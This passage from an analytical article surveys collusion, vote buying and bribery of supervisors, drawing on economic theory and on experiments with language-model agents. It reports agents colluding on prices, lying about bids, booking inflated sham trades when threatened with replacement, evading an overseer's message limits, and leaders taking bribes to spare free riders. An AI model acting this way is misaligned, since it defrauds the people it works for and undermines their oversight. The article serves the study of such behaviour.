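| Messages, an overseer and pressure | $96.16 | $450 |

Sellers who could talk made more attempts to coordinate, and their asking prices grew more alike. But their average price was only 52 cents above the competitive level, well within the margin of error, and they earned less in total than sellers who couldn't talk. Dividing profits by the average margin gives an estimate of roughly 43 trades when sellers could talk and 79 when they couldn't, out of a possible 150. They lost sales by holding out for a better price, although the two groups' profit estimates are uncertain enough to overlap.

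Pressure from management had a much larger effect on prices. Sellers received a message from the chief executive warning that management was tracking the average price of their trades and would decommission them if their margins were poor. This gave each seller its own reason to hold out for a high price, so a price of $96 doesn't prove they were colluding.

The overseer read the sellers' messages. If it found the highest level of collusion, it limited all sellers to five characters per message. Some sellers then tried to coordinate with symbols such as a downward arrow. Oversight reduced prices when there was no pressure but made almost no difference when there was.

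In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, Anto and Vazquez tested three forms of oversight on pairs of pricing agents and found that the effect depended on the model. A veto brought Claude Sonnet 4 to the competitive price, while a single request to revise pushed DeepSeek-Chat V3 past it. GPT-5.4 mini stayed above the competitive price under all three.

In *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, three buyers and three sellers traded for eight rounds and could send private messages. Sellers agreed on minimum prices and took turns making the most profitable trade, without paying each other. One seller, using the model Grok 4, told another to sit out when it couldn't make a profit.

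OpenAI's o3 graded the logs for illegal conduct on a scale of 10. The share of games scoring at least 7 ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4. These scores are a weak measure of harm because they reflect what agents wrote, not how far prices rose. o3 was also one of the 13 models in the study. It gave high scores to some deals between a buyer and a seller, who may simply have been bargaining.

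Agents don't have to bid what they say they will. *Profit is the Red Team* (2026) describes a first-price auction in which an agent suggested avoiding a bidding war, said it was inclined to bid around 15, and then bid 20. B could similarly mislead A about its bid in the tender, but a payment that A owes only after B's bid is public would give B a reason to keep its word.

### Collusion without talk, and after the reward ends

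Agents can also keep prices high without exchanging messages. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which pricing agents quickly did this, and their written plans expressed concern about price wars. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) discusses experiments with two prompts, neither of which told the agents to collude. The prompt that emphasised long-run profit led to higher prices than the one that said lower prices can increase sales.

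This silent coordination seems to weaken as groups grow. *Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion* tested repeated Dutch auctions in which bidders decided when to accept a platform's posted payout. Small groups kept prices above the competitive level, but larger ones went back to competing. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that adding sellers also tended to reduce collusion in a pricing game, though less consistently.

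Agents don't need side payments if nobody has to stand down. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), agents bid for shares of a resource, and each agent's share was proportional to its bid. If two agents each bid 0.5, each gets half the resource and a profit of 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half, but its profit rises to 0.9. Agents using Google's Gemini lowered their bids together without exchanging messages, although the prompt had explained this strategy and recommended it. A tender with a single winner is harder to rig this way because the other bidders have to lose.

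Removing the reward may not stop agents that have already learned to cooperate against the rules. Cahyono (2026) tested this in *Sticky Collusion*, using a game devised by Shi, Zhang and Yang. Cahyono reports that they saw collusion in 94% of runs across ten models. In the game, two agents check each other's code and may approve it only after seeing a complete log, but the log is always too long to send. Approving anyway usually earns more points, so the agents start to accept each other's summaries.

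Cahyono waited until pairs had formed this habit and then told them the rewards had stopped. The agents still approved each other's work in 56% to 100% of later rounds, depending on the model. Replacing one agent broke up the pair, but the remaining agent often kept breaking the rule. While the reward continued, many of these agents fell back into the habit with their new partners. Wiping both agents' memories ended the habit.

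The agents may just have been adapting sensibly to a rule that nobody could follow. When Cahyono told them that complete logs would now fit, they almost always rejected faulty work. The game also involved no auction and no payments. But if the result carried over to bidding, a firm that cut off A's payments to B might not have a competitive tender again until it reset both agents.

### Money between rival language models

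None of these experiments let rivals pay each other. Agrawal and colleagues, the LessWrong post and *Profit is the Red Team* tested only communication between rivals, and the Dutch auctions and the resource game didn't allow any. No published experiment appears to have let language-model bidders in an auction make side payments.

The nearest example is *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), a simulated coffee supply chain with two farms, two roasters and two retailers. An agent runs each firm and can message or buy from any other, so one roaster could pay its rival by buying something from it at an inflated price. The researchers put each of eight models in charge of one roaster for 90 simulated days and told it to maximise net income. None of them traded with or messaged the rival roaster.

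That changed when the researchers gave both roasters a revenue target of $20,000 in 30 days and threatened to replace them if they missed it. GPT-6 Astra suggested that the two roasters sell each other 30 kilograms of coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, so that each could record $30,000 in revenue. The researchers ran each pairing three times. Kimi K3.1 Pro and a second copy of GPT-6 Astra made inflated trades in every run, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in two. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the same target but always refused. Adding one sentence that either warned of an audit or prohibited fraud stopped the inflated trades.

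The two bills cancelled out, and with 90 days to pay, neither fell due before the simulation ended, so these deals didn't pay anyone to stop competing. But a one-sided deal could hide a payment to stand down in an overpriced purchase, just as A could disguise a bribe as a document check.

In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono piloted a double auction with GPT-6-Luna, but the agents didn't bid competitively even when they had no history together. This is a problem for anyone who wants to run the missing experiment on paying rival bidders. If agents already keep prices high without being paid, a researcher can't tell what effect a payment had.

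*Collusion through communication in auctions* compares first-price and second-price auctions with human bidders under three conditions: no communication, free communication, and communication with the option to transfer money after seeing the result. Researchers could run the same conditions with language models that compete by default, and add a fourth in which promises are binding. In a first-price auction where the bidders value the item at 1 and 0.5, they could test whether agents offer a rival anything close to 0.25 to stand down.

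## Buying votes

A bidder who pays a rival to withdraw from a tender may have to replace much of the profit the rival gives up. A vote can cost far less, because one vote often doesn't change the outcome, so a voter may lose little by selling it. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2000) showed that an outsider can sometimes buy a committee's decision without paying anyone.

### A bribe that nobody collects

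Suppose the firm's three-member panel votes on a proposal to give A the job, and two yes votes are enough to pass it. C's bid is better, so the firm will cut every member's budget by $10 if the proposal passes. Without side payments, all three would vote no. A then privately promises each member $11 for a yes vote, but only if exactly two members vote yes. In that case both yes votes are pivotal, since the proposal would fail if either of those members switched.

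The table shows what one member gains or loses, depending on what the other two do.

| The other two members | This member votes yes | This member votes no |
|---|---|---|
| Both vote no | 0 | 0 |
| One votes yes, one votes no | 11 − 10 = 1 | 0 |
| Both vote yes | −10 | −10 |

The member's choice matters only if the other two split, in which case voting yes costs it $10 and earns it $11. If the other two vote the same way, its vote doesn't change whether the proposal passes, and voting yes earns it nothing because A pays only when there are exactly two yes votes.

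Voting yes is therefore weakly dominant, meaning it is never worse than voting no and is sometimes better. All three members are in the same position, so they all vote yes. With three yes votes instead of two, A owes nothing. The members have lost $30 between them. A would have made the same offer even if the job had been worth only $1 to it, whereas a single official with $10 at stake would have wanted at least $10.

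However, all three voting no is also an equilibrium. If the other two vote no, a member who switches to yes changes nothing and earns nothing. Dal Bó excludes this outcome because voting yes can't hurt a member and would pay off if one colleague also voted yes, perhaps by mistake. It is reasonable to assume that careful voters would act on this, but language models might keep voting no. A can remove the doubt by also offering one cent for each yes vote that isn't pivotal. Voting yes is then strictly better in every row of the table, and the whole panel costs A three cents.

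### What the trick needs, and what raises the price

The outsider, A, must be able to see how each member voted and pay accordingly. Dal Bó's *Bribing Voters* (published version, 2007) calls the outsider's ability to reward decisive votes differently a key condition. The members must also believe that A would pay if the vote did split. A doesn't need to know exactly what each member would lose, as long as it knows an upper limit and can credibly promise more.

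Suppose the members know about one another's offers and ignore any set of promises that adds up to more than the job is worth to A. Dal Bó proves that A can still win while paying almost nothing if the job is worth more to A than the combined losses of some pair of members, here $20. A therefore does better if the panel thinks it is rich and desperate to win, whereas a buyer normally wants to seem poor or uninterested.

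The price rises if A has to use simpler offers. If A can pay only for a member's own vote, it has to cover two members' full losses, which costs $20. If A can pay only according to the result, it needs slightly more than $20. In a larger committee with an odd number of members, *N*, these offers cost about (*N* + 1)/2 times one member's loss.

Members may also answer for their own votes. Suppose that each one loses an amount $\eta$ for voting yes, whether or not the proposal passes, on top of the loss $\theta$ that all of them suffer if it does. The firm might, for instance, replace any panel agent that backs a bad bid. A's minimum cost is then

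$$\min\{2(\eta + \theta),\ 3\eta\}.$$

The second amount combines an ordinary bribe with the pivotal one. A pays all three members for their personal losses and promises the extra $\theta$ only for a pivotal vote, so A never has to pay it. With $\theta = 10$ and a personal loss of $5 each, the panel costs A $15. With a personal loss of $30 each, buying two members outright for $80 is cheaper.

Promising each other to vote no doesn't protect the members, because each still does better by voting yes once A has added its one-cent bonus. It would help if they made a binding agreement, before A's offers, that each will pay $5 to every colleague who votes no. Anyone who votes yes then gives up $10 more than without the agreement, and A's cost rises to $30. Dal Bó doubts that most committees have the money or the means to enforce such a pact. Agents with wallets might find it easier, since they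 could lock their deposits in a blockchain program before the vote.

The members could instead change the voting rule. Under unanimity, every yes vote is pivotal, so A would owe all three payments and the trick fails. Dal Bó considers a committee that can switch to unanimity by secret ballot after hearing the outsider's offers. The protection depends on how many members have to support the switch:

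| Votes needed to switch to unanimity | A's approximate minimum cost |
|---|---|
| All three | $10 |
| Two | $20 |
| One | $30 |

If all three must agree, A can block the change by paying just one member. If any member can force the change alone, A has to compensate all three, which it will do only if the job is worth more to A than the members lose. But this rule gives every member a veto over every proposal, which would make most real committees useless.

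### Bribing more members than necessary

Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2024), in *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences*, show that when members don't know how the others will vote, paying three members can be the cheapest approach even if two votes are enough. Their buyer can pay a member only for that member's own vote, which rules out Dal Bó's pivotal offers. They also assume that if there are several equilibria, members play the one in which the proposal is most likely to fail.

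In their three-member example, each member would lose an amount *v* if the proposal passes. Each *v* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only that member knows it. The buyer knows the range and wants to be certain that the proposal passes. If it bribes only two members, it needs both votes. Either member could lose almost 1, so each bribe has to be 1, for a total of 2.

If the buyer bribes all three, each member is less likely to be pivotal. A member compares the bribe *b* with its expected loss from voting yes, which is *v* times the chance that its vote decides the result. Suppose the other two vote yes whenever their own losses are below some cutoff *v*. The chance that exactly one of them does so is 2*v*(1 − *v*). A member whose loss is right at the cutoff is indifferent when

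$$b = v \times 2v(1 - v) = 2v^2(1 - v).$$

The right-hand side peaks at 8/27, or about 0.30, when *v* is 2/3. If the buyer offers slightly more than that, no cutoff can satisfy the equation, and the only equilibrium left is for everyone to vote yes. Three bribes of just over 8/27 cost about 0.89 in total, less than half the price of two bribes.

For larger committees that vote simultaneously, Louis-Sidois and Musolff prove that the cheapest number of equal bribes is at least

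$$\min\{\tfrac{3}{2}m - 1,\ n\},$$

where *m* is the number of votes needed and *n* is the size of the committee. With 21 members and a threshold of 11, the buyer would bribe at least 16. The more the members' possible losses vary, the more of them it pays to bribe. Doubling both the committee and the threshold less than doubles the total cost, because each member of a large committee is less likely to be pivotal.

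Someone reviewing the tender therefore shouldn't look only at close votes. Pivotal offers can also produce any result from a majority with one vote to spare up to a unanimous decision, depending on how many members receive them. A 3–0 vote for A could result from an excellent bid or from either of these schemes.

### When two buyers compete

C may also try to buy the panel. *Vote Buying* (Dekel, Jackson and Wolinsky, 2008) models two parties that take turns making offers to voters and cannot lower an offer once they have made it. The paper compares up-front payments with campaign promises. An up-front payment buys control of a vote, whatever the result. A campaign promise is a benefit the party owes only if it wins, and the voter remains free to vote either way.

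One of their examples fits the panel if A and C can make only promises, in whole dollars. Member 1 prefers A by $3.10, member 2 prefers A by $2.10, and member 3 prefers C by $5.10. Winning is worth $2.20 to A and $4.20 to C. Member 2 is the cheapest to sway, so the bidding could go as follows:

1. C promises member 2 $3, which outweighs its preference for A.
2. A promises member 2 $1, which wins it back.
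3. C raises its promise to $4, and A raises its own to $2.
4. C would now have to promise $5, more than winning is worth to it, so it gives up.

A wins and pays $2. But A's victory is worth $7.40 to A and the two members who prefer it, whereas C's would have been worth $9.30 to C and member 3. The result is inefficient because only voters near the middle received offers, so member 3's strong preference never affected the bidding.

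*Vote Buying* (2004), an earlier version by Dekel, Jackson and Wolinsky, models parties that buy votes up front with fixed budgets. If voters care little about how they cast their own votes, the party with the larger budget wins while spending almost nothing. The weaker party can see that it would lose, so it doesn't buy votes, and the stronger party has no bids to beat.

The weaker party can make votes more expensive by promising payments, even if it loses and never has to pay them. Suppose A has $90, C has $30, and each of the three members prefers A by 50 cents. If A and C can pay only up front, A wins without spending anything. But if C can also make promises, it can offer every member $10 at no risk, because it will owe the money only if it wins. A then has to pay two members $10 each.

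The cheap victory also depends on both sides being able to keep responding. Dekel and colleagues contrast it with an older model by Groseclose and Snyder, in which each buyer moves only once. The second buyer can then buy the cheapest majority, so the first needs at least twice as much money to be sure of winning. *PoliticalSim* (Onami, Takayanagi and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar order in a simulated legislature, where language models act as interest groups that offer legislators money for their votes and the losing side bids second. Whoever makes the last offer in a tender with a fixed deadline might have the same advantage.

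A vote's outcome is efficient if the side with more at stake in total wins. Dekel and colleagues find that the outcome can be efficient or inefficient with up-front payments, with promises or with no vote buying. When money decides the vote, the result is efficient if the parties' budgets are proportional to what their supporters stand to gain. This could happen if voters fund the parties. In the 2004 version, voters take turns donating before the bidding starts, and each can give up to the full amount they have at stake. The side with more at stake then wins, apart from small rounding effects, because its supporters know that they will lose unless they keep giving.

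Nothing like this connects A's budget to the firm's interests. A's owner may have more money than C's because it is a larger company or because it has been overcharging for translations.

### Paying the people who lose

The same kind of payment can also make a good decision possible. *Stabilizing Welfare-Maximizing Decisions via Endogenous Transfers* gives an example with five agents and two options. Option 2 is the default, and option 1 replaces it only if all five agree.

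| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Agent 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 11 | 17 |
| Option 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 13 |
| Option 1 after transfers | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 17 |

Option 1 has a higher total payoff but would leave agents 1, 3 and 4 worse off, so they would block it. Agent 5 promises to pay them 2, 1 and 1 respectively if option 1 wins. With these payments, no agent loses by agreeing, and agent 5 ends up with 7 instead of 3. The paper proves that under a consensus rule like this one, some set of transfers always leads to a stable result with the highest total payoff. A result is stable if no group of agents, including all of them together, could do better by changing their promises and votes.

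The outcome depends largely on requiring consensus. If three votes out of five were enough, agent 5 could give agent 2 a token amount and agent 3 slightly more than 1, without compensating agents 1 and 4 for their losses. For majority voting and similar rules, the paper shows that only options with the highest total payoff can be stable, but it doesn't prove that a stable arrangement always exists.

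This fits Dal Bó's result that pivotal bribes fail under a unanimity rule, because the rule makes it too expensive to buy approval for a proposal that does more harm than good.

However, the five agents vote on their own behalf, whereas the panel members vote on the firm's. If A paid each member $11 to make up for a $10 budget cut, the firm would still have a worse translation. To make this a fair exchange, A would have to compensate the firm, for example by lowering its price.

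### What a secret ballot hides from the buyer

If A can't see how anyone voted, a panel member can take A's $50 and still vote for C. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (Keeler and Smyth, 2026) defines ballot secrecy as a guarantee that nobody, including the people who run the election, learns how a voter voted. The modern secret ballot, which began in the Australian colonies in 1856, made all ballot papers identical. Before that, each party could print its own, and anyone could recognise a party's paper by its size and style.

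Electronic systems can get a similar effect with encryption. In one design that Keeler and Smyth describe, each voter posts an encrypted vote to a public list. Officials combine the encrypted votes and decrypt only the total. They can also split the decryption key so that no single official can read an individual vote. Voters can check that their ballots are on the list, and anyone can check the count.

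Secrecy from onlookers isn't enough if the voter wants to prove how it voted. In a scheme like this, the voter's software picks a random number when it encrypts the vote. If a panel agent kept that number and gave it to A, A could repeat the encryption and confirm the vote. To prevent vote selling, a system must also be receipt-free, meaning that voters can't prove their choices afterwards.

Even a perfect secret ballot doesn't hide the result from A. In Dal Bó's example, A can still promise money to two members if it wins, so secrecy only raises its cost from nothing to just over $20. Secrecy also prevents the firm from knowing which member backed a bad bid. Dal Bó finds that secret votes are better when the members care mostly about the result, and that public votes are better when the people the members represent can judge individual votes well and replace members who vote badly. The firm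 could try to get both benefits by hiding the votes from bidders and showing them to a reviewer, as long as the reviewer doesn't sell the information.

Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2025), in *B-Privacy*, give a condition that explains what secrecy changes. A voter who prefers no will accept a bribe to vote yes if

$$\Delta_i\, U_i \le \alpha_i\, b_i.$$

On the left, $U_i$ is how much the voter prefers no, and $\Delta_i$ is how much its vote changes the chance that no wins. On the right, $b_i$ is the bribe, and $\alpha_i$ is how much voting yes raises the voter's chance of being paid. If votes are public, $\alpha_i$ can be 1, and a voter who is unlikely to change the result will accept a small bribe. If the buyer sees only who won, voting yes raises the chance of payment exactly as much as it raises the chance that yes wins, so $\alpha_i$ equals $\Delta_i$. The two cancel, and the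 bribe has to cover the voter's full loss, $U_i$.

### How published totals give votes away

Most elections publish the vote totals as well as the winner. When all votes count equally, the totals usually reveal little about how individuals voted, although a 3–0 result would show A how every panel member voted. When votes have different weights, the totals can reveal much more. Breckenridge and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has 1.2 votes while everyone else has exactly 1. If the result is 1,507 for yes and 2,510.2 for no, Alice must have voted no.

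The firm would have this problem if it weighted its panel by past performance. With weights of 1, 1.3 and 1.6, each possible total for A can come from only one combination of members.

Breckenridge and colleagues measured the problem in decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), groups whose members vote with blockchain tokens. A member's voting weight usually depends on how many tokens it holds. DAO votes eventually become public, so the researchers could treat the ballots as secret, try to infer them from the totals, and check their answers.

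First, they removed any voter whose weight was greater than an option's total, since that voter must have chosen something else, and repeated this step. Then, when no more than 45 voters remained, they searched for combinations of weights that added up exactly to the published totals. Token balances often run to 18 decimal places, so usually only one combination fits.

Across 3,844 proposals in 31 DAOs, these methods exposed at least one vote in 81.0% of cases and every vote in 29.2%. Among proposals with 45 or fewer voters, they exposed every vote in 90.1%. In the rest of these small proposals, voters with identical weights had voted differently, so no method could tell them apart.

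The proposed remedy is to publish the correct winner but add random noise to the totals. Breckenridge and colleagues set the noise so that 95% of the time the published figure would be off by at most 10% of the total voting weight. They then estimated the smallest bribery budget that would give a buyer a 90% chance of reversing each result. The table shows how much each method raised that budget compared with publishing every vote.

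| What the organisation publishes | All 3,582 proposals | 649 proposals where at least five voters would have to switch |
|---|---|---|
| Winner and noisy totals | 1.5 times | 4.1 times |
| Winner only | 2.9 times | 14.2 times |

These estimates come from a simulation. The researchers had to guess how strongly each voter felt from how it had voted, and they tested only a few ways for a buyer to spread its money. The comparison between methods is more reliable than the estimated size of any one bribe, because the comparison changed little when they varied how uncertain the buyer was about voters' preferences.

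The improvement is small overall because a few large holders control many DAOs. If one voter has more than half the weight, anyone can infer that voter's choice from the result, and noise can't hide it. A three-member panel has little more protection, since one or two votes can reverse any of its decisions.

Buyers already use these systems openly. Breckenridge and colleagues describe a vote-buying market worth more than $250 million around Curve, a blockchain trading protocol. They also report that a service called LobbyFi controls 8% to 14% of the votes on major proposals at Arbitrum, a blockchain network.

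### Elections among language-model agents

Theories of vote buying assume that voters understand offers and buyers keep their word. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested language models that often did neither. Five agents, each instructed to maximise its own earnings, played a 20-round game. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a shared pool. The game multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among the agents.

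In the version with elections, the agents elected a manager every five rounds. The manager could see what each agent had contributed and reward or punish individuals. Each token it spent on a reward gave the recipient three. Before each election, the manager defended its record, and the candidates made speeches and could send private messages offering deals to individual voters. The candidate with the most votes won, and the manager could vote for itself.

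Seyedin and colleagues compared elections for an unpaid manager with elections for a manager who earned 5 extra tokens a round, or 25 over a term. The table shows the number of private deal offers per 100 agent-rounds, the length of one full game. Every agent in a group used the same model.

| Model | Unpaid manager | Paid manager |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen Plus | 12.0 | 26.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.0 | 23.8 |
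| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0 | 4.2 |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 |

Paying the manager gave agents an incentive to seek the job, and three models that had made no offers began making them. The increase for Claude was small, and the researchers ran only a few games per setting and reported no measure of variation. The models tested are also much less capable than current ones.

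Some of the "deals" in the table aren't bribes. A language model sorted the private messages into categories, and the researchers haven't checked its choices against human judgement. In one message counted as a deal offer, Claude promises to "reward those who cooperate" and asks for the recipient's vote, which is close to an ordinary campaign promise. In another, Qwen offers to contribute 10 tokens if the other agent does the same, and doesn't mention a vote.

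Agents usually broke their deals. When the researchers could trace both the vote and the reward, both sides kept the deal in 18% of cases. The voter broke it in 39% and the manager in 33%. Nothing in the game enforced these promises, and a manager who had already won had little reason to spend its own tokens on a past supporter. Voters who had gone unrewarded might ignore an offer like A's $11.

It is unclear whether the deals changed any results. When all five agents used the same model, the first elected manager won all 27 later elections. In groups with different models, the manager lost 4 of 48. Seyedin and colleagues attribute the managers' rare losses to the voting rule, because the challengers split the opposition vote. Every election they held allowed private messages, so no comparison isolates the effect of the offers.

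The experiment also varied disclosure, but only of the manager's punishments. In the open version, everyone saw whom the manager had punished and why. In the hidden version, only the punished agent knew, and in the anonymous version even that agent didn't know who had done it. The researchers counted how often agents contributed much less or more than they had publicly said they would. Claude's rate rose from 0% in the open version to 0.6% in the hidden one and 2.0% in the anonymous one, and Grok's rose from 0% to 2.6% and 4.3%. Qwen's was about 21% in both the open and anonymous versions. With so few games, the small changes could be noise.

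None of this shows what would happen if the group could read the private deals. Voters might punish a candidate who bought support, or they might learn the going rate and ask for the same. Baltaji and Varshney studied the disclosure of payments, but their agents paid an unelected leader.

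## Paying the agent that monitors or punishes

A firm appoints a supervisor because it can't check everyone's work itself. For the same reason, it can't easily tell whether the supervisor's reports are true. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) analysed what happens when a worker can secretly pay the supervisor who reports on the work.

### A supervisor paid to stay silent

In Tirole's example, a worker makes parts, and the firm sees them arrive but can't see how many are faulty. A supervisor inspects a sample and reports the faults. If secret payments are impossible, the firm can pay the supervisor a fixed wage, so the supervisor has no reason to lie. It can then pay the worker less when the supervisor reports more faults.

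Suppose A has won the tender, and the firm deducts $10 from A's fee for each mistake the overseer reports. The overseer finds 12 mistakes, which would cost A $120. The overseer earns the same fee whatever it reports, so if A pays it $50 to report no mistakes, both gain at the firm's expense. A then has no reason to translate carefully, and the firm has no reason to pay for an overseer. If secret payments were impossible, the firm could learn everything the overseer knows by paying it a wage, but Tirole concludes that when they are possible, the firm learns nothing however much it pays.

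Paying the overseer a bounty for each reported mistake wouldn't solve the problem. With a $4 bounty, A and the overseer together still gain $6 by hiding a mistake. With a $10 bounty, they gain nothing by hiding mistakes, but the overseer can promise in advance to pass the bounties on to A, so mistakes cost A nothing. With a $15 bounty, they would profit from extra mistakes.

If the firm can later observe something else that reflects quality, such as customer complaints, it can tie the supervisor's pay to that. Tirole also notes that the problem can disappear if the supervisor bears the whole financial result of the work, but few supervisors can take that risk. An overseer agent whose account belongs to the firm can't take it at all, because any loss would fall on the firm.

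Tirole expected most hidden payments to be favours, because money can be used as evidence. A defence contractor that hires the official who supervised it can always say that it wanted the official's talent. A could similarly give the overseer computing time or overpay it for checking a document. Such exchanges usually depend on an unwritten understanding that develops over repeated dealings, so Tirole suggested moving supervisors between workers fairly often or using outside consultants. However, outsiders often have less access to the information they need.

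A firm can also replace the supervisor's judgement with fixed rules. This removes the discretion that a bribe could influence, but the firm loses the benefit of that discretion in unusual cases. Tirole argues that organisations already restrict their supervisors to prevent such bribes. A low number of known bribes therefore doesn't prove that the risk is small.

In Tirole's model, the supervisor finds the faults and then hides them. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds a deal in which the worker pays the supervisor to stop monitoring. In the tender, the overseer could submit a false report on A's translation or never open the translation. A reviewer could expose the false report by rereading the translation, but might mistake a missing check for a backlog.

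### When people can pay the punisher

In theory, a supervisor accepts any deal that leaves it better off. *Corrupting cooperation and how anti-corruption strategies may backfire* (Muthukrishna, Francois and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment on what people do, in which 274 participants in Canada played in groups of four to seven. In each round, every player received ten points to keep, put into a shared pool or offer to the group's leader. Each point in the pool gave every player either 0.3 or 0.6 points, depending on the group, so contributing raised the group's total but left the contributor with fewer points.

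For each player, the leader could accept the offer, punish the player or do neither, so a player whose payment was accepted could not be punished. The software picked a new leader at random every round, which prevented the long relationships that worried Tirole. The instructions never called the payments bribes.

When players could pay the leader, contributions were 25% lower than in the same game without payments. Some leaders could take three times as many points from a player for the same punishment budget, and these stronger leaders were about twice as likely to accept bribes. When the pool's return was low, stronger leaders raised contributions in the game without payments but lowered them in the game with payments. If the pool returns 0.3 points to the leader for each point contributed, the leader gains more when a player hands over a full point as a bribe than when the player contributes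 it.

The researchers then tried two kinds of disclosure. Partial disclosure showed players how much the leader had contributed. Full disclosure also showed everyone's contributions and offers, without names, and what the leader did about each one. The table gives the changes in contributions, in standard deviations. The disclosure columns show changes relative to the game in which payments were allowed but hidden.

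| Setting | Effect of allowing payments | Effect of partial disclosure | Effect of full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low pool return, weak leader | −0.21 | −0.10 | −0.01 |
| Low pool return, strong leader | −0.53 | −0.01 | +0.47 |
| High pool return, weak leader | −0.39 | +0.09 | +0.24 |
| High pool return, strong leader | −0.57 | +0.13 | +0.32 |

Full disclosure repaired most of the damage in three settings. In the fourth, where the leader was weak and the pool paid little, full disclosure had no effect and partial disclosure made matters worse.

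Muthukrishna (2018), in *Corruption, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Prosocial Institutions*, explains the effect of disclosure by what players learn from it. They see what others are doing, which discourages bribery only if they also believe that bribery is wrong. If the pool pays little and the leader can't punish free riders effectively, bribing the leader is the sensible choice, and players mainly learn from disclosure how much to pay.

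### The same game with language models

Baltaji and Varshney adapted this game for groups of five language-model agents. One agent led the group for all 15 rounds, and every agent in a group ran on the same model, either GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Haiku 5.5. They ran 4,320 games, 20 for each combination of settings.

The leaders decided separately whether to accept a member's offer and whether to fine that member for it. The human experiment in *Corruption Perceptions and Revealed Behavior* (2026) also separates these decisions, so any leniency is the leader's own choice.

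An agent's payoff for one round is

$$\pi_i = e_i - c_i + \rho C - \sum_{j \neq i} x_{ij} + \sum_{j \neq i} x_{ji} - f_i.$$

Agent *i* starts the round with $e_i = 10$ points and contributes $c_i$ of them. The group contributes $C$ points in total, and each one pays every agent $\rho$, which was 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 depending on the game. The two sums are the payments the agent makes and receives, and $f_i$ is its fine, though nobody can fine the leader.

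Suppose $\rho$ is 0.5. If all five agents contribute everything, each gets 25 points. If one member contributes nothing, it gets 10 + 0.5 × 40 = 30 points, and the others get 20 each. The member therefore gains 5 points by free riding, so a fine of more than 5 points from the leader would make free riding a loss.

Payments between agents cancel out of the group's total, but fines remove points from the game. Total earnings are

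$$W = \sum_i e_i + (5\rho - 1)C - \sum_i f_i.$$

When $\rho$ is 0.5, each contributed point adds 1.5 points to the total. A fine of 6 points therefore leaves the group better off only if it raises contributions by more than 4 points. A leader can harm the group by punishing too much as well as too little.

All the agents had instructions to maximise their own earnings. Some leaders had no other goal (*self-interested* in the table below). Others also had a responsibility to maximise the group's combined earnings (*mixed*), and some of these had to put the group first if the two goals conflicted (*group-first*).

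Baltaji and Varshney compared games without payments, games with payments, and games with payments and a scripted free rider. The free rider contributed nothing and offered the leader one point every round. They ran each type of game with and without disclosure. The table shows the group's average earnings per round, first without disclosure and then with it.

| Model and leader | No payments | Payments allowed | Scripted free rider added |
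|---|---|---|---|
| Luna, self-interested | 92.5 / 98.4 | 84.7 / 78.5 | 72.2 / 61.2 |
| Luna, mixed | 84.8 / 88.6 | 79.7 / 78.5 | 66.7 / 58.5 |
| Luna, group-first | 97.2 / 98.3 | 91.8 / 90.0 | 74.7 / 72.1 |
| Haiku, self-interested | 83.3 / 81.8 | 73.7 / 76.5 | 60.7 / 58.0 |
| Haiku, mixed | 75.1 / 74.1 | 72.4 / 73.0 | 60.2 / 56.5 |
| Haiku, group-first | 65.6 / 70.0 | 63.2 / 69.0 | 61.5 / 56.2 |

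For comparison, a group earns 50 points a round if nobody contributes and the leader imposes no fines. If everyone contributes everything, it earns 125 on average across the three values of $\rho$.

### What a small offer bought

Self-interested Luna leaders fined free riders that had made no offer an average of 7.7 points, and those that had made one an average of 1.8. At the average pool return, a member gains 5 points by free riding, so it loses 2.7 points overall if it is fined 7.7. A member that pays the leader one point and is fined 1.8 still gains 2.2.

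Leaders instructed to care about the group were still more lenient when there was an offer. The average fine was 0.4 with an offer and 2.1 without one under mixed leaders, and 0.7 with an offer and 2.3 without one under group-first leaders. Even the higher fines were too small to make free riding unprofitable at the average pool return, which meant many members of these groups could profit from free riding without bribing anyone.

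Luna members also seemed to learn from the leader's response. When a free rider made an offer and escaped a fine, it did the same in the next round 75% to 83% of the time, depending on the leader's instructions. Members whose offers were rejected raised their next contribution by 1.2 to 2.9 points. Without disclosure, allowing payments reduced Luna groups' earnings by 5.5% to 8.4%.

Haiku members almost never offered their leaders anything, and leaders tended to impose heavier fines on the few who did. But groups with self-interested Haiku leaders earned 11.5% less when the rules allowed payments. Average fines in these groups rose by about a quarter, including for members who had offered nothing, and contributions fell by 16%. Groups with the other Haiku leaders showed no significant change. An overseer that resists bribes can therefore still harm the group by setting penalties badly.

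Without disclosure, adding the scripted free rider cut the earnings of Luna groups by a further 15% to 19%. Some of that loss would occur even if the other agents did not react. If $\rho$ is 0.5 and an ordinary member would have contributed 5 points, replacing it with one that contributes nothing lowers the group's earnings by 7.5 points. Baltaji and Varshney subtracted this expected loss and found that the other agents' reactions accounted for 2.3 to 9.0 percentage points of the decline. With disclosure, those reactions accounted for 10.9 to 16.5 percentage points.

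### What members learned from disclosure

Under disclosure, all members could see one another's past contributions and fines, every offer to the leader, and whether the leader accepted it. Across the 12 comparisons between hidden and disclosed games that allowed payments, disclosure significantly lowered earnings in six, raised them in one and made no clear difference in five.

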